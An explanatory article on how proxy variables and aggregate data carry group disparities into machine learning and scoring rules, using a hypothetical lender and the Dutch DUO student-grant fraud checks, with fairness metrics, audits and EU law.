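# How proxy variables and aggregate data carry group disparities into machine learning models

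## What "no personal data" leaves in a dataset, and how group gaps are measured

Banks, insurers, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use machine learning models to sort people. These models are trained on past records, each of which pairs inputs (an income, a postcode, a type of course) with a label, the recorded outcome the model is meant to predict, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Training searches for the pattern of inputs that best predicts the label. The organisation then applies that pattern to new people and acts on the result, for instance by granting a loan or sending an inspector.

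A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination. US law separates disparate treatment, deciding by a protected attribute or a close stand-in for it, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others. A similar concept to disparate impact in EU law is called indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, explains that indirect discrimination depends on the effects of a practice, regardless of intent. An organisation can still justify the practice if the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

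The usual precaution is unawareness, which means building a model without giving it the protected attribute. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of an employer leaving gender and ethnicity off résumés. "No personal data" has several meanings, and differences between groups can survive under every one of them. A model built with no personal data can therefore still raise a fairness problem, despite the argument that it cannot because the data are not about anyone. The size of the differences is partly a matter of arithmetic, so some numbers are useful first.

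### Two districts

A hypothetical lender has 2,000 loan applicants, 1,000 from North district and 1,000 from South. Each applicant belongs to group A or group B, and group membership is a protected attribute. Group A has 800 applicants in North and 200 in South, while group B has 200 in North and 800 in South. In the lender's past records, 10% of borrowers in North and 20% in South defaulted. Within each district, both groups defaulted at the same rate.

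The lender's model has a single input, the past default rate of the applicant's district. The lender approves applicants from districts with a rate below 15%, so it approves everyone in North and no one in South. If this year's applicants behave like earlier ones, the results will be as follows.

| | A in North | A in South | B in North | B in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
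| Would default | 80 | 40 | 20 | 160 |
| Would repay | 720 | 160 | 180 | 640 |
| Lender's decision | approve | refuse | approve | refuse |

Adding up the columns gives each group's base rate, the share of the group recorded as having the outcome being predicted. For group A it is (80 + 40) / 1,000, or 12%, and for group B it is (20 + 160) / 1,000, or 18%. Where people live accounts for all of the 6-point difference. Yet the lender, using a model whose inputs amount to two percentages, approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

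### Four things the phrase can mean

People who describe a model as free of personal data often mean only that the data contain no protected attributes. The data may still include everything else, even names and street addresses. Leaving out protected attributes is called unawareness, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written at the lending company Upstart, describes it as the typical way to limit disparate treatment in regulated fields such as lending.

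The phrase can also mean that the data contain no names or other identifiers. For example, a hospital might replace each patient's name with a code and store the key separately. This protects patients from curious readers, but the table may still include protected attributes such as sex and ethnic origin. Anyone with the key can also link each row to a patient and act on it.

In a stricter sense, "no personal data" means that the records are anonymous or synthetic. An anonymous record describes a real person whom nobody can realistically identify anymore. Software generates synthetic records, which describe no real person but together reproduce the statistical patterns of a real table. A model learns from those patterns, so if the lender trained on a faithful synthetic copy of its loan records, it would recover the same 10% for North and 20% for South, and it would refuse the same people.

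In its strictest sense, "no personal data" means that the data describe only places or other units. An aggregate feature, such as the district default rate, is an average or count for a school, area or other unit that an organisation uses to score the people in it. Pricing by area works the same way. Zuiderveen Borgesius reports that Princeton Review, a US company, sold online tutoring at prices from $6,600 to $8,400 depending on the customer's area. Journalists found that people from neighbourhoods with many Asian residents got a higher price 1.8 times as often as other customers, whatever their income. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks the company probably did not set out to discriminate. It may simply have tested prices by neighbourhood and found places where people bought just as much at the higher price.

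Stricter meanings of "no personal data" generally carry less privacy risk, but there is no reason for group disparities to shrink as well. The information needed to detect those disparities does tend to disappear. An auditor can quickly compare approval rates between ethnic groups using a table that omits names but records ethnic origin, but cannot make that comparison from two district averages. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the resulting tension in European law, where many methods for tackling discrimination assume that the organisation holds sensitive data, but strict rules prevent many organisations from holding it.

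### What the law counts as personal data

When organisations call a dataset safe, they often have the legal meaning of personal data in mind. In the EU, Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can identify them, directly or indirectly, from details such as a name, an identification number, location data, or factors specific to their physical, genetic, economic, cultural or social identity.

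That definition is broad, and removing names is not enough to take data outside it. The same article calls the hospital's procedure pseudonymisation. The European Commission states in its public guidance that pseudonymised data remain personal as long as someone can use them to re-identify a person. Anonymous data fall outside the regulation. Recital 26, as reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, exempts anonymous information from the principles of data protection, including when it is used for statistics or research.

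On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidelines on how to apply the GDPR, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for public consultation. Under the draft, data are anonymous if they do not relate to a natural person, or if they relate to a person who is neither identified nor identifiable. The same file can therefore be anonymous for one organisation but not for another.

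Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical record relates to the patient through its content. The value of a house relates to the owner through its purpose when an authority uses it to set the owner's taxes. The EDPB's example of effect is a taxi firm that collects the location of its cars to plan better routes and can therefore also see when each driver takes a break. On this account, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which does not require a name.

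The EDPB warns that many techniques can extract facts about individuals from aggregate figures that seem to describe only groups. The law firm Freshfields gives a simple example in its summary of the draft. A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report shows that five of the six earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. It is much harder to isolate one person in this way from a default rate over a thousand people, so the lender's two percentages are very likely anonymous.

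A lender can use a dataset that contains no personal data to decide who gets a loan. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a model which says that 80% of the people in some postcode pay their bills late. The model is not personal data, because it refers to no individual, but data protection law applies again when an organisation uses it on an individual. To do that, the lender needs only the applicant's home address. An organisation can therefore truthfully say that it trained a model without personal data and still use it to make thousands of decisions about people.

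Imperial College London's *Defining research* quotes the GDPR's description of statistical research, in which the result is "not personal data, but aggregate data" and is not usually used to support decisions about any particular person. That description does not seem to have been written for the lender's case, where an aggregate result is used to support such decisions.

The definition of personal data may also change. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (22 October 2026) that the Commission had proposed an amendment under which data would not necessarily count as personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. The member states agreed to keep the present wording, and the European Parliament had not yet settled its position. A narrower definition would let organisations describe more of their datasets as free of personal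 data without changing what a model can learn from them.

Unlike data protection law, EU law on indirect discrimination applies whether or not a criterion came from personal data. It covers an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. "Approve North, refuse South" is a criterion of that kind, and the lender would have to justify it.

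Some datasets involve no groups of people to compare, such as a factory's records of pump vibration, used to train a model that predicts when a bearing will wear out. The question of group disparities comes up only if the model's output distributes something among people. If a landlord used the same kind of model to choose which lifts to repair first, tenants in some buildings would wait longer than tenants in others, and it would make sense to ask who was waiting longer. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives a real example in Street Bump, an app that drivers in Boston used to report road conditions from their phones. The reports are about potholes rather than people, but if fewer poor people own smartphones, the app records fewer of the potholes in poor neighbourhoods, and the city repairs fewer of them. Boston set out to correct for this.

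### How other inputs carry the missing attribute

A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that lets someone at least partly infer a protected attribute. Sharma, following Weerts and colleagues, calls a single such input a simple proxy and a set of inputs that jointly allow the inference a complex proxy. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives a first name on a résumé as an example of a simple proxy and a person's browsing history as an example of a complex one. District is a simple proxy, because anyone who guesses that an applicant from North belongs to group A will be right four times out of five.

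Deleting a protected attribute from a dataset doesn't remove the information if other data correlates strongly with it. Barocas and Selbst, in a 2016 paper quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, call these cases redundant encodings, because membership in the protected class is already present in the other data. Hardt and colleagues made the same point in machine learning that year, and Ceccon and colleagues cite both papers when they call unawareness, the practice of leaving out the protected attribute, ineffective. A proxy need not look suspicious. A 2009 study of Facebook users found that the share of a man's friends who identified as gay was a good indicator of his own orientation, even though he had not disclosed it.

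In the two-district example, both groups default at 10% in North and 20% in South, so once the lender knows the district, group membership adds nothing to the prediction. A model with both inputs would produce the same scores as a model with district alone, so unawareness changes no decisions. It would change decisions if the lender had no district data. A model with group membership as its only input would score A at 12% and B at 18%, and with the cut-off at 15% the lender would approve all of A and none of B, which would clearly be disparate treatment. Replacing group membership with district reduces the approval gap from 100 percentage points to 60.

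*Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) explains how models can come to rely on proxies even when developers have no bad motive. Protected attributes often help to predict repayment or job performance. If developers withhold them, the trained model relies on other traits that carry much of the same predictive information. If postcodes are also excluded, the model will use something else that correlates with race, perhaps a little less closely, and the same happens with each further exclusion.

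Deleting proxies one by one also discards useful information, because many of them predict the outcome for reasons other than their correlation with group membership. Hellman notes that a US zip code correlates with race but also with wealth and income, which directly affect whether someone can repay a loan. Some organisations delete proxies anyway. Zuiderveen Borgesius mentions a US firm that scores job applicants and leaves out the distance between home and work because neighbourhoods differ in their racial make-up.

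The strength of a proxy can be measured in more than one way. Ceccon and colleagues train a second model to guess the protected attribute from all the other inputs. They report its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Adult, a standard test dataset for predicting income, the AUC for gender is 0.93. In a German credit dataset, it is 0.79 for being 25 or younger. For ethnicity, it is 0.69 in the COMPAS data on reoffending and 0.68 in Folktables, a dataset on employment. In the example of the invented lender, district alone gives 0.80, which is well within the range of these datasets.

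An overall score like this can miss an input that reveals group membership for only some people. Sharma gives the example of a yes-or-no input that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for only some of its members. The input reveals little about group membership across the whole dataset, but anyone with a "yes" must belong to the group, and a flexible model can single those people out. Sharma therefore tests each input for the value, or range of values, that reveals the most about group membership.

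The test also has to allow for the size of the group. Suppose a lender called an input a proxy whenever one of its values indicated membership of a group with 95% certainty. For a group that makes up half the population, that value would have to be 19 times as common inside the group as outside it. For a group that makes up 3%, it would have to be about 614 times as common, so the rule would rarely protect small groups. Sharma instead proposes using the same ratio for groups of every size. In the two-district example, an address in North is four times as common in group A as in group B (80% against 20%). Sharma lets the organisation decide what ratio is high enough, and suggests using inputs that reviewers have already examined and accepted, such as credit scores, as reference points. Scholars disagree about which links, statistical, historical or intentional, make the use of a proxy discriminatory.

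### Measuring the gap

Each metric below compares a rate across the groups, but the metrics differ in which applicants they count. In the formulas, P(approve | A) is the share of group A that the lender approves, and the bar means "given". Approval is the favourable decision. A refusal is a flag, because the lender is predicting that the applicant will default.

**Demographic parity** holds when the lender selects each group at the same rate. The usual measure of a departure from it is the difference:

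P(approve | A) − P(approve | B) = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60

The **adverse impact ratio** uses the same two rates and divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by the comparison group's:

P(approve | B) / P(approve | A) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. According to Sharma, lenders use this measure to establish whether a model has a disparate impact. Neither version needs data on who later repaid, so both are practical where reliable outcome data is hard to get. Ceccon and colleagues name employment, credit and criminal justice as such areas.

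The same property invites an objection. Group B does default more often, 18% against 12%, so perhaps a careful lender ought to approve fewer of its members. **Equal opportunity** answers this by counting only the people who merit the favourable decision and asking whether each group receives it at the same rate. Here those are the applicants who would repay:

P(approve | repay, A) = 720 / 880 = 81.8%

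P(approve | repay, B) = 180 / 820 = 22.0%

The gap is still almost 60 points. The lender turns away 640 of the 820 people in group B who would repay, so a difference in repayment between the groups cannot explain the gap.

The **false positive rate** is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the organisation flags all the same:

P(refuse | repay, A) = 160 / 880 = 18.2%

P(refuse | repay, B) = 640 / 820 = 78.0%

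For this lender, the measure is equivalent to equal opportunity, because the two rates for a group add up to 100%. It is a more natural choice when a flag leads to something unpleasant, such as a fraud investigation.

The **false discovery rate** sounds almost the same. It is the share of flagged people who turn out not to have the predicted outcome:

P(repay | refuse, A) = 160 / 200 = 80%

P(repay | refuse, B) = 640 / 800 = 80%

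The false discovery rate is the same for both groups. It uses the same numerators as the previous metric, 160 and 640, but divides them by the number of people the lender refused instead of the number who would repay. The lender refuses four times as many people in group B and is wrong about the same share of refusals in each group, so the rate does not reflect that more people in B are wrongly refused.

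**Calibration by group** holds when a given score corresponds to the same actual outcome rate in every group:

P(default | score s, A) = P(default | score s, B), for every score s

The lender's model produces two scores, 10% and 20%. Among people with a score of 10%, 80 of the 800 in group A default, as do 20 of the 200 in group B. Among people with a score of 20%, 40 of the 200 in group A default, as do 160 of the 800 in group B. Each score therefore equals the default rate in both groups. The lender approves only people with a score of 10%, so 10% of approved applicants in each group default.

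This last figure deserves some suspicion because it is the easiest one for a lender to check. A loan book covers only the people who got loans, not whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the lender cannot calculate equal opportunity from it without further assumptions. But finding the default rate among approved borrowers takes a single query, provided the lender has some record of who belongs to which group. This lender would find 10% for both groups and might well conclude in good faith that its model is fair.

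**Parity conditional on a feature** compares approval rates among people who share some characteristic, in this case the district:

P(approve | North, A) = P(approve | North, B) = 100%

P(approve | South, A) = P(approve | South, B) = 0%

The gap vanishes again when applicants are compared within the same district. Such comparisons are often reasonable. For example, if two groups apply for different sizes of loan, it makes sense to compare people who asked for similar amounts. But the result depends entirely on which variables are held fixed. When a model has one input and the organisation applies a fixed cut-off, everyone with the same input gets the same decision, so parity conditional on that input is automatic, even if the input is race. Comparing applicants within districts is therefore informative only if there is an independent reason to accept district as a fair basis for refusing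 people.

The lender's decisions look badly skewed when measured by approval rates, equal opportunity or the false positive rate, and not skewed at all when measured by calibration, the false discovery rate or parity within districts. All of these figures are correct. Disputes over real systems can involve the same conflict between measures, as one did over COMPAS, a tool that parts of the US use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS does not use race as an input. In 2016 ProPublica found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the charge of unfairness, and Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the disagreement as mainly about which standard of fairness to apply. Building the model more carefully would not necessarily have settled the dispute, because a calibrated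 score generally cannot also have equal error rates when base rates differ between groups.

### What the cut-off does

The model's average risk score is 12% for group A and 18% for group B, which accurately reflects the groups' 6-point difference in risk. The gap grows to 60 points in approvals because the lender turns each score into a yes or a no.

Both gaps begin with the same quantity, the degree to which the groups live apart. The share of group A in North exceeds the share of group B in North by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The gap in risk is that figure multiplied by the difference in default rates between the districts:

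0.6 × (20% − 10%) = 6 points

The gap in approvals is the same figure multiplied by the difference in approval rates between the districts:

0.6 × (100% − 0%) = 60 points

The second line does not include the default rates. Suppose 14.9% of borrowers defaulted in North and 15.1% in South. The difference in risk between the groups would shrink to a negligible 0.12 percentage points, but with the same 15% cut-off, the lender would still approve 80% of A and 20% of B.

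Changing the decision rule can also shrink the gap. If the lender moved the cut-off to 25%, it would approve everyone, and the approval gap would be zero with the same model and scores. If it lent to everyone and charged each borrower for the expected loss, group B would pay 50% more than group A on average for that part of the price (18 against 12). That is still a disparity, and perhaps an unlawful one, but it is much smaller than the disparity from refusing loans. An audit that examines only the model, and not the rule for acting on its scores, could miss most of what happens to people.

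A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the applicants who would repay: 88% of group A and 82% of group B, for an adverse impact ratio of 0.93. The actual ratio in this example is 0.25. Nearly all of the shortfall arises because the lender assigns the same 20% risk to all 1,000 people in South, although 800 of them would have repaid. Leaving out personal data therefore causes a large part of the gap. More personal data about each applicant could reduce it, although no real lender has perfect foresight and individual records bring proxies of their own.

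### When the records are wrong

So far the example has assumed that the lender's records are correct. Equal opportunity, both error rates and calibration all depend on the label, so an inaccurate label makes them inaccurate too.

Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that had far more applicants than places in the 1980s and built a computer program to help sort them. The program learned from the admission files of earlier years, so its label was a past human decision. It performed well against that label, but it disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background because the people who made the earlier decisions had done so.

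Ceccon and colleagues studied how this kind of error combines with proxies. They falsified training labels in standard datasets by changing a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. Then they trained ordinary models without the protected attribute and tested them on data with the original labels. For gender in the Adult data, the equal opportunity gap was 0.08 with no falsified labels, 0.21 when they falsified one in five of the women's favourable outcomes, and 0.55 when they falsified all of them. For ethnicity in the Folktables data, the same changes had little effect. The gap was 0.05 both with no falsified labels and with one in five falsified, and 0.09 with all of them falsified.

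The likely reason is that the proxies differ in strength, with an AUC of 0.93 in one dataset and 0.68 in the other. When the other inputs reveal group membership, a model can learn to lower its predictions for that group in particular. When they do not, the false labels lower predictions for everybody, which reduces accuracy but creates a smaller gap between groups. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the inputs most closely tied to the protected attribute, one after another, the effect of the false labels weakened. The experiment is limited, as they acknowledge, because its "unbiased" test data are the original datasets, with whatever errors those already contained. Even so, it suggests that withholding the protected attribute gives some protection against unfair records when the proxies are weak, but very little when they are strong.

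Suppose some of the two-district lender's default labels are wrong. People in South actually default at the same 10% rate as people in North, but the lender's office there records late payments as defaults, so the records show 20%. The two groups would then be equally good borrowers, but the lender would still refuse 80% of group B, and the scores would look perfectly calibrated for both groups when checked against those same records.

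## Dutch student-grant checks: three neutral inputs that tracked migration background

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs) used three proxies together to decide which students' addresses to check. Students who live away from their parents get about €200 a month more in grants than students who live at home, and some claim the larger grant without having moved out. DUO could not visit everyone, so it gave each recipient a risk score, which its staff used when choosing whom to investigate.

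The inputs were the student's type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. None of them concerned ethnicity, nationality or country of birth. The data were still personal, since DUO knew each student's name, address and citizen service number.

In June 2023 the broadcaster NOS and the news site Investico reported on 376 cases in which lawyers had defended students accused of lying about their address. In 97% of the cases, the student had ethnic minority roots. According to DutchNews' *Ethnic minority students more often accused of financial fraud* (2023), a DUO spokesman responded, "We don't know what a student's background is", and said the agency did not select on it. As far as later audits could tell, that was true. The 97% came from a skewed sample, people who had hired a lawyer, but it was fairly close to later official figures, in which students of non-European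 background made up 79% to 85% of those who formally objected to a finding of misuse, depending on the year.

### How the score worked

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, print the whole rule. It fits on one line:

score = education factor × (points for distance and age + correction)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational education (MBO 1-2), 1.1 for the two higher levels (MBO 3-4), 1.0 for higher professional education (HBO) and 0.8 for university. The points came from a table, which gave 5 to a student over 25 who lived more than 50 km from their parents and 120 to a student of 18 or younger with the same postcode as their parents. The correction added at most 30 points for certain mismatches between the ages in DUO's records and those in the municipal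 register. Without the correction, students aged 19 or 20 scored as follows.

| Distance from parents | MBO 1-2 | MBO 3-4 | HBO | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | 114 | 105 | 95 | 76 |
| 2–5 km | 90 | 83 | 75 | 60 |
| 5–10 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 10–20 km | 48 | 44 | 40 | 32 |
| Over 50 km | 24 | 22 | 20 | 16 |

DUO divided the 0–180 scale into six categories: very high (80 and above), high (60–79), medium (40–59), low (20–39), very low (1–19) and unknown (0). The top two counted as high risk. DUO classified a student as "unknown" when it had no address for the parents and so could not calculate the distance.

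People wrote this rule by hand. DUO developed it with municipalities and their fraud investigators during a pilot before 2012, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The first outside audit, which the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) summarised for parliament, found no self-learning algorithm or artificial intelligence. Trained models use proxies because they help to predict the outcome, but that explanation does not apply directly here, since the rule involved no training and no label. Its designers chose the inputs and weights because they seemed sensible.

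### 160 combinations

With four types of education, five age bands and eight bands of known distance, the rule sorted students into 160 cells. Leaving aside the correction, everyone in a cell got the same score. It follows that the share of any group that the rule labelled high risk depended only on how the group was spread over the cells:

P(high risk | group) = sum of P(cell | group) over all high-risk cells

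In the published table, 80 of the 160 cells score 60 or more, which counts as high risk. Distance from the parents has the largest effect. Of the 60 cells within 2 km, 57 are high risk, while only one of the 60 cells beyond 10 km is. Education has a smaller effect. For MBO 1-2, 23 of the 40 cells are high risk, compared with 15 of the 40 for university.

The share of students with a non-European migration background also varied with type of education and distance from parents. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the second outside audit, by the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit, counts students in this group if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. In 2014 the group made up 22.0% of all recipients, but 63.3% of those in MBO 1-2 and 13.2% of those at university. It made up over 40% of students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% of those living more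 than 50 km away. Both inputs therefore raised the group's scores.

Age had the opposite effect to the other two inputs. The rule gave younger students more points, but the share of students with a non-European background was roughly stable up to age 22 and rose to 43.2% among those aged 25 to 50. Algorithm Audit calls age an inverse proxy and found that it did not cancel out the effect of the other two inputs.

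Looking at the inputs one at a time can mislead, though. Youth alone is only weakly related to origin, but among young students, 44% to 55% of those who lived close to their parents had a non-European background, compared with 8% to 11% of those who lived far away. Distance is strongly related to origin for most students but barely related for those in MBO 1-2, where the share with a non-European background was 57.5% within a kilometre and 53.5% beyond 50 km. Together, the three inputs form a complex proxy. A reviewer who checked each input separately could easily have passed age, and might have passed distance.

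### An audit built on counts

The first audit could not determine whether the rule disadvantaged students with a migration background, because nobody involved had data on origin. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had that data. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* describes how DUO sent the office its records, including each student's citizen service number, cell, risk category and the outcome of any check. The office matched them to its own data on countries of birth and returned only totals, such as the number of students in a risk category who had a non-European background, so neither DUO nor the auditors learned any individual student's origin. The office rounded every count to the nearest ten and published nothing on groups smaller than ten. The five years of data covered 1,401 groups of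 students.

For demographic parity that is enough, because the measure needs only two totals for each group. The 2014 population had 248,649 students. The rule put 42,800 of them in the high-risk categories, and 36.0% of those had a non-European background. The rate for the group is therefore

(0.360 × 42,800) / (0.220 × 248,650) ≈ 28%

Algorithm Audit reports that this was 2.0 times the rate for students of Dutch origin, which was therefore about 14%. The counts cover the entire population, so they have no sampling error.

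The choice of 2014 matters because the same ratio was 0.9 in 2019, which suggests that the rule very slightly favoured students of non-European background that year. The populations differ, since after 2015 only vocational students could newly claim the grant, but the "unknown" category seems to explain more of the change. DUO often had no parental address for students who had themselves migrated, such as refugees, and a missing address meant a score of zero. The audit's counts imply that about 41% of the non-European group got a zero in 2019. Among students who received an actual score, roughly 48% of that group were high risk, against 34% of everyone else. The same calculation for 2014 gives 37% against 16%. The rule therefore still scored the group higher in 2019, though by a smaller margin, but the missing addresses masked this difference in the overall ratio.

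### From the score to the front door

DUO staff picked students for visits by hand, going down each region's list in order of score and following written instructions, so a high score did not by itself trigger a visit. In all, they picked only about 1% of recipients. The ratios below, all from Algorithm Audit, compare students of non-European background with students of Dutch origin.

| Stage | 2014 | 2019 |
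|---|---|---|
| High risk according to the score | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Picked by staff for a check | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Picked, among high-risk students | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Picked, among low-risk students | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Picked, among students of unknown risk | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The largest disparity arose after the score had done its part. For the two-district lender, the gap between the groups vanished among applicants from the same district, because the model decided everything. Here it remained among students in the same risk category. Some of that could be an effect of the score after all, since the high-risk categories run from 60 to 180 and staff started at the top. But if staff had picked evenly from the very highest category, 43.5% of the students they picked would have had a non-European background. Among the high-risk students they did pick, the figure was 73.9%. (The 2019 figure for low-risk students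 rests on only about 60 people and should not carry much weight.)

Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and did not examine how the disparity arose, but the instructions to staff contain some possible causes. Staff were to skip student houses and care institutions, and to consider whether a student was living with relatives, how many people shared the floor space, and how far away the parents lived, which the risk score had already counted. The first audit had found that staff picked students living within 2 km of their parents much more often than the scores warranted. Students can live with an aunt or a brother and still qualify for the grant, and one lawyer told the journalists that students with ethnic minority roots do so more often.

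The adverse impact ratio compares how often each group receives the favourable decision, which here means not being selected for inspection. About 97% of students of non-European background and more than 99% of students of Dutch origin were not selected, for a ratio of about 0.97. An auditor who looked only at that number would see almost perfect equality, although the first group was six times as likely to be selected. When the unfavourable decision is rare, the ratio has to compare the rates of unfavourable decisions instead.

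The outcomes of the visits are harder to interpret because which group fared worse depends on the measure of error. Of the 2,810 home visits to students in the 2014 population, 1,570 found no misuse. Students of non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found no misuse. In the other 1,240 cases, DUO concluded that the student had claimed the grant wrongly, and 86.3% of these students had a non-European background. These totals imply that the false discovery rate, the share of a group's visits that found no misuse, was about 40% for the non-European group and 83% for everyone else.

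Per recipient, DUO recorded misuse about 22 times as often in the non-European group as among everyone else, because it made about 6.2 times as many visits and recorded about 3.6 times as many findings per visit. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings mostly to excessive checking, which fits the difference in visits. The higher rate of findings per visit could mean that misuse was more common in this group, as a defender of the checks might argue. It could also mean that staff had selected recipients from the two groups on different evidence, or that inspectors judged them differently. Algorithm Audit could not separate these explanations, and the random samples DUO had taken were too small to help.

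The findings were not always solid either. Ad Valvas' *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that DUO sometimes withdrew a grant based on only a few conversations with neighbours, and that it lost one in four of the court cases students brought.

### Why error rates were out of reach

Equal opportunity and the false positive rate would be a better reply to the defender than parity, because they compare only students who were entitled to the grant, but nobody can calculate them for the score itself. Holstege and colleagues report a known outcome for only 3,179 of the nearly 300,000 students in the two years they studied. In 2014, DUO labelled 42,800 students high risk, and staff picked about 2,400 of them for checks. Whether the remaining 40,000 were living where they said is unknown. The few known outcomes are also a poor guide to the rest, because students were selected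 for checks using the score and staff judgment.

The ratio of 3.0 for fruitless visits is based on all students in each group, whereas a ratio of false positive rates would be based only on those entitled to the grant. This difference probably matters less than it seems. If misuse was rare in both groups, the two ratios are nearly the same. If misuse was more common among students of non-European background, a smaller share of them were entitled, and the ratio of false positive rates was higher than 3.0.

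### Looking for the gap without data on origin

Few organisations can ask a national statistics office to match their records, and companies usually cannot. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom worked for Algorithm Audit, therefore tested what an auditor could have found without any data on origin. Their tool searches the inputs and decisions for clusters of similar people whom the rule treated differently.

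The clustering procedure starts with all students in one cluster. At each step, it takes the cluster in which the high-risk label varies most and splits it in two using k-modes, a method that assigns each student to the new cluster whose typical education, age and distance best match theirs. It stops when further splits would create clusters below a minimum size. The researchers built the clusters on 80% of the students and compared the rates on the other 20%, because the procedure searches for differences and would find some by chance in the data used to build the clusters. They excluded students of unknown risk, leaving 214,599.

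| | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Cluster 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Cluster 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Cluster 1 consists entirely of university students, most of them living far from their parents. Cluster 3 has more vocational students, and they live closer to their parents. The last column was not used in the clustering. The researchers calculated it afterwards by averaging the share of non-European students, which Statistics Netherlands had found for each of the 160 cells, over the cells in each cluster. In the 2019 data the tool produced two clusters. In one, 17% of students were labelled high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 46% and 36%.

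The match is encouraging, but this was an easy test. Education, age and distance almost entirely determine the high-risk label, and the tool received exactly those three inputs, so it was almost certain to find clusters with different rates. Without the last column, DUO would have learned only that the rule flagged vocational students living near their parents, which the scoring table already shows. DUO was missing the connection with migration background, and to find it the researchers needed either the official counts or someone who knew the student population well enough to guess.

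The clusters also match non-European background only roughly. The researchers estimate that only about a third of the non-European students with a score were in cluster 3, and that most students in cluster 3 did not have a non-European background. The cluster boundaries depend on the settings. In an earlier run for the official audit, which used a different minimum cluster size, the cluster with the highest rate (53%) contained only MBO 3-4 students. An auditor who followed up only that cluster would have missed MBO 1-2, where the share of non-European students was highest.

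Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts and say that it cannot establish unlawful discrimination. That seems right. The tool is probably most useful for a complicated model, where nobody can see the pattern in a table.

### Why DUO could not justify the rule

Under EU law, a gap between groups can be indirect discrimination unless the rule that causes it is justified by its aim and means. The Court of Justice has held that a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers was indirect discrimination, since more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women. DUO, like the lender with its rule about districts, could try to justify its criteria by their aim and means.

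Preventing misuse of public money is a legitimate aim, and the first audit concluded that profiling by risk had been effective, but the evidence for DUO's three inputs was weak. When the auditors compared the inputs with the random samples from 2014 and 2017, they found too little evidence that education or age was related to misuse. Distance did predict misuse, but only in the 2014 sample, only for some distances, and apparently only for HBO and university students. None of the three inputs had clear support for vocational students, who got the highest education factors and included the largest share of students with a migration background. The auditors also found no sign that DUO had tested the rule for bias when designing it or in the decade that followed.

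The education minister stopped use of the score in mid-2023, and DUO switched to random checks. The minister apologised on 1 March 2024, after the consultancy PwC had concluded that the system discriminated indirectly (DutchNews, *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes*, 2024). PwC had used migration figures by postcode. Two months after the apology, when the counts from Statistics Netherlands arrived, the minister told parliament that the bias seemed even stronger than the first investigation had suggested.

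In October 2024 a district court threw out the evidence in one student's case because DUO had obtained it through a discriminatory selection. The following month, in Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter to parliament, a new minister accepted that the discrimination had no justification and announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment resulting from the old selection process. The government set aside €61 million for this, which affected about 10,000 students. The minister acknowledged that some of the money would go to people who had deliberately cheated. The ministry could not identify them because the existing evidence was inadmissible and it could not collect new evidence about where someone had lived years earlier.

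The Dutch data protection authority published its own finding on 11 November 2024. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, a legal news summary, the authority found that DUO had chosen its criteria based on "experience and common sense". Because the distinctions between students had no objective justification, the authority held that processing their data breached Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR, which requires processing to be lawful and fair. Using an unjustified proxy can therefore breach data protection law as well as equality law, even when every input is ordinary administrative data.

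### The law on testing for bias

DUO did not record students' origin, and Algorithm Audit attributes this to the GDPR. Article 9 allows organisations to process special categories of data, including data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion or health, only under a short list of exceptions. Age and sex are not special categories, so an organisation can usually test for effects related to them. Equality law also holds it responsible for effects related to ethnic origin, but it can measure those only with data it is generally not allowed to process.

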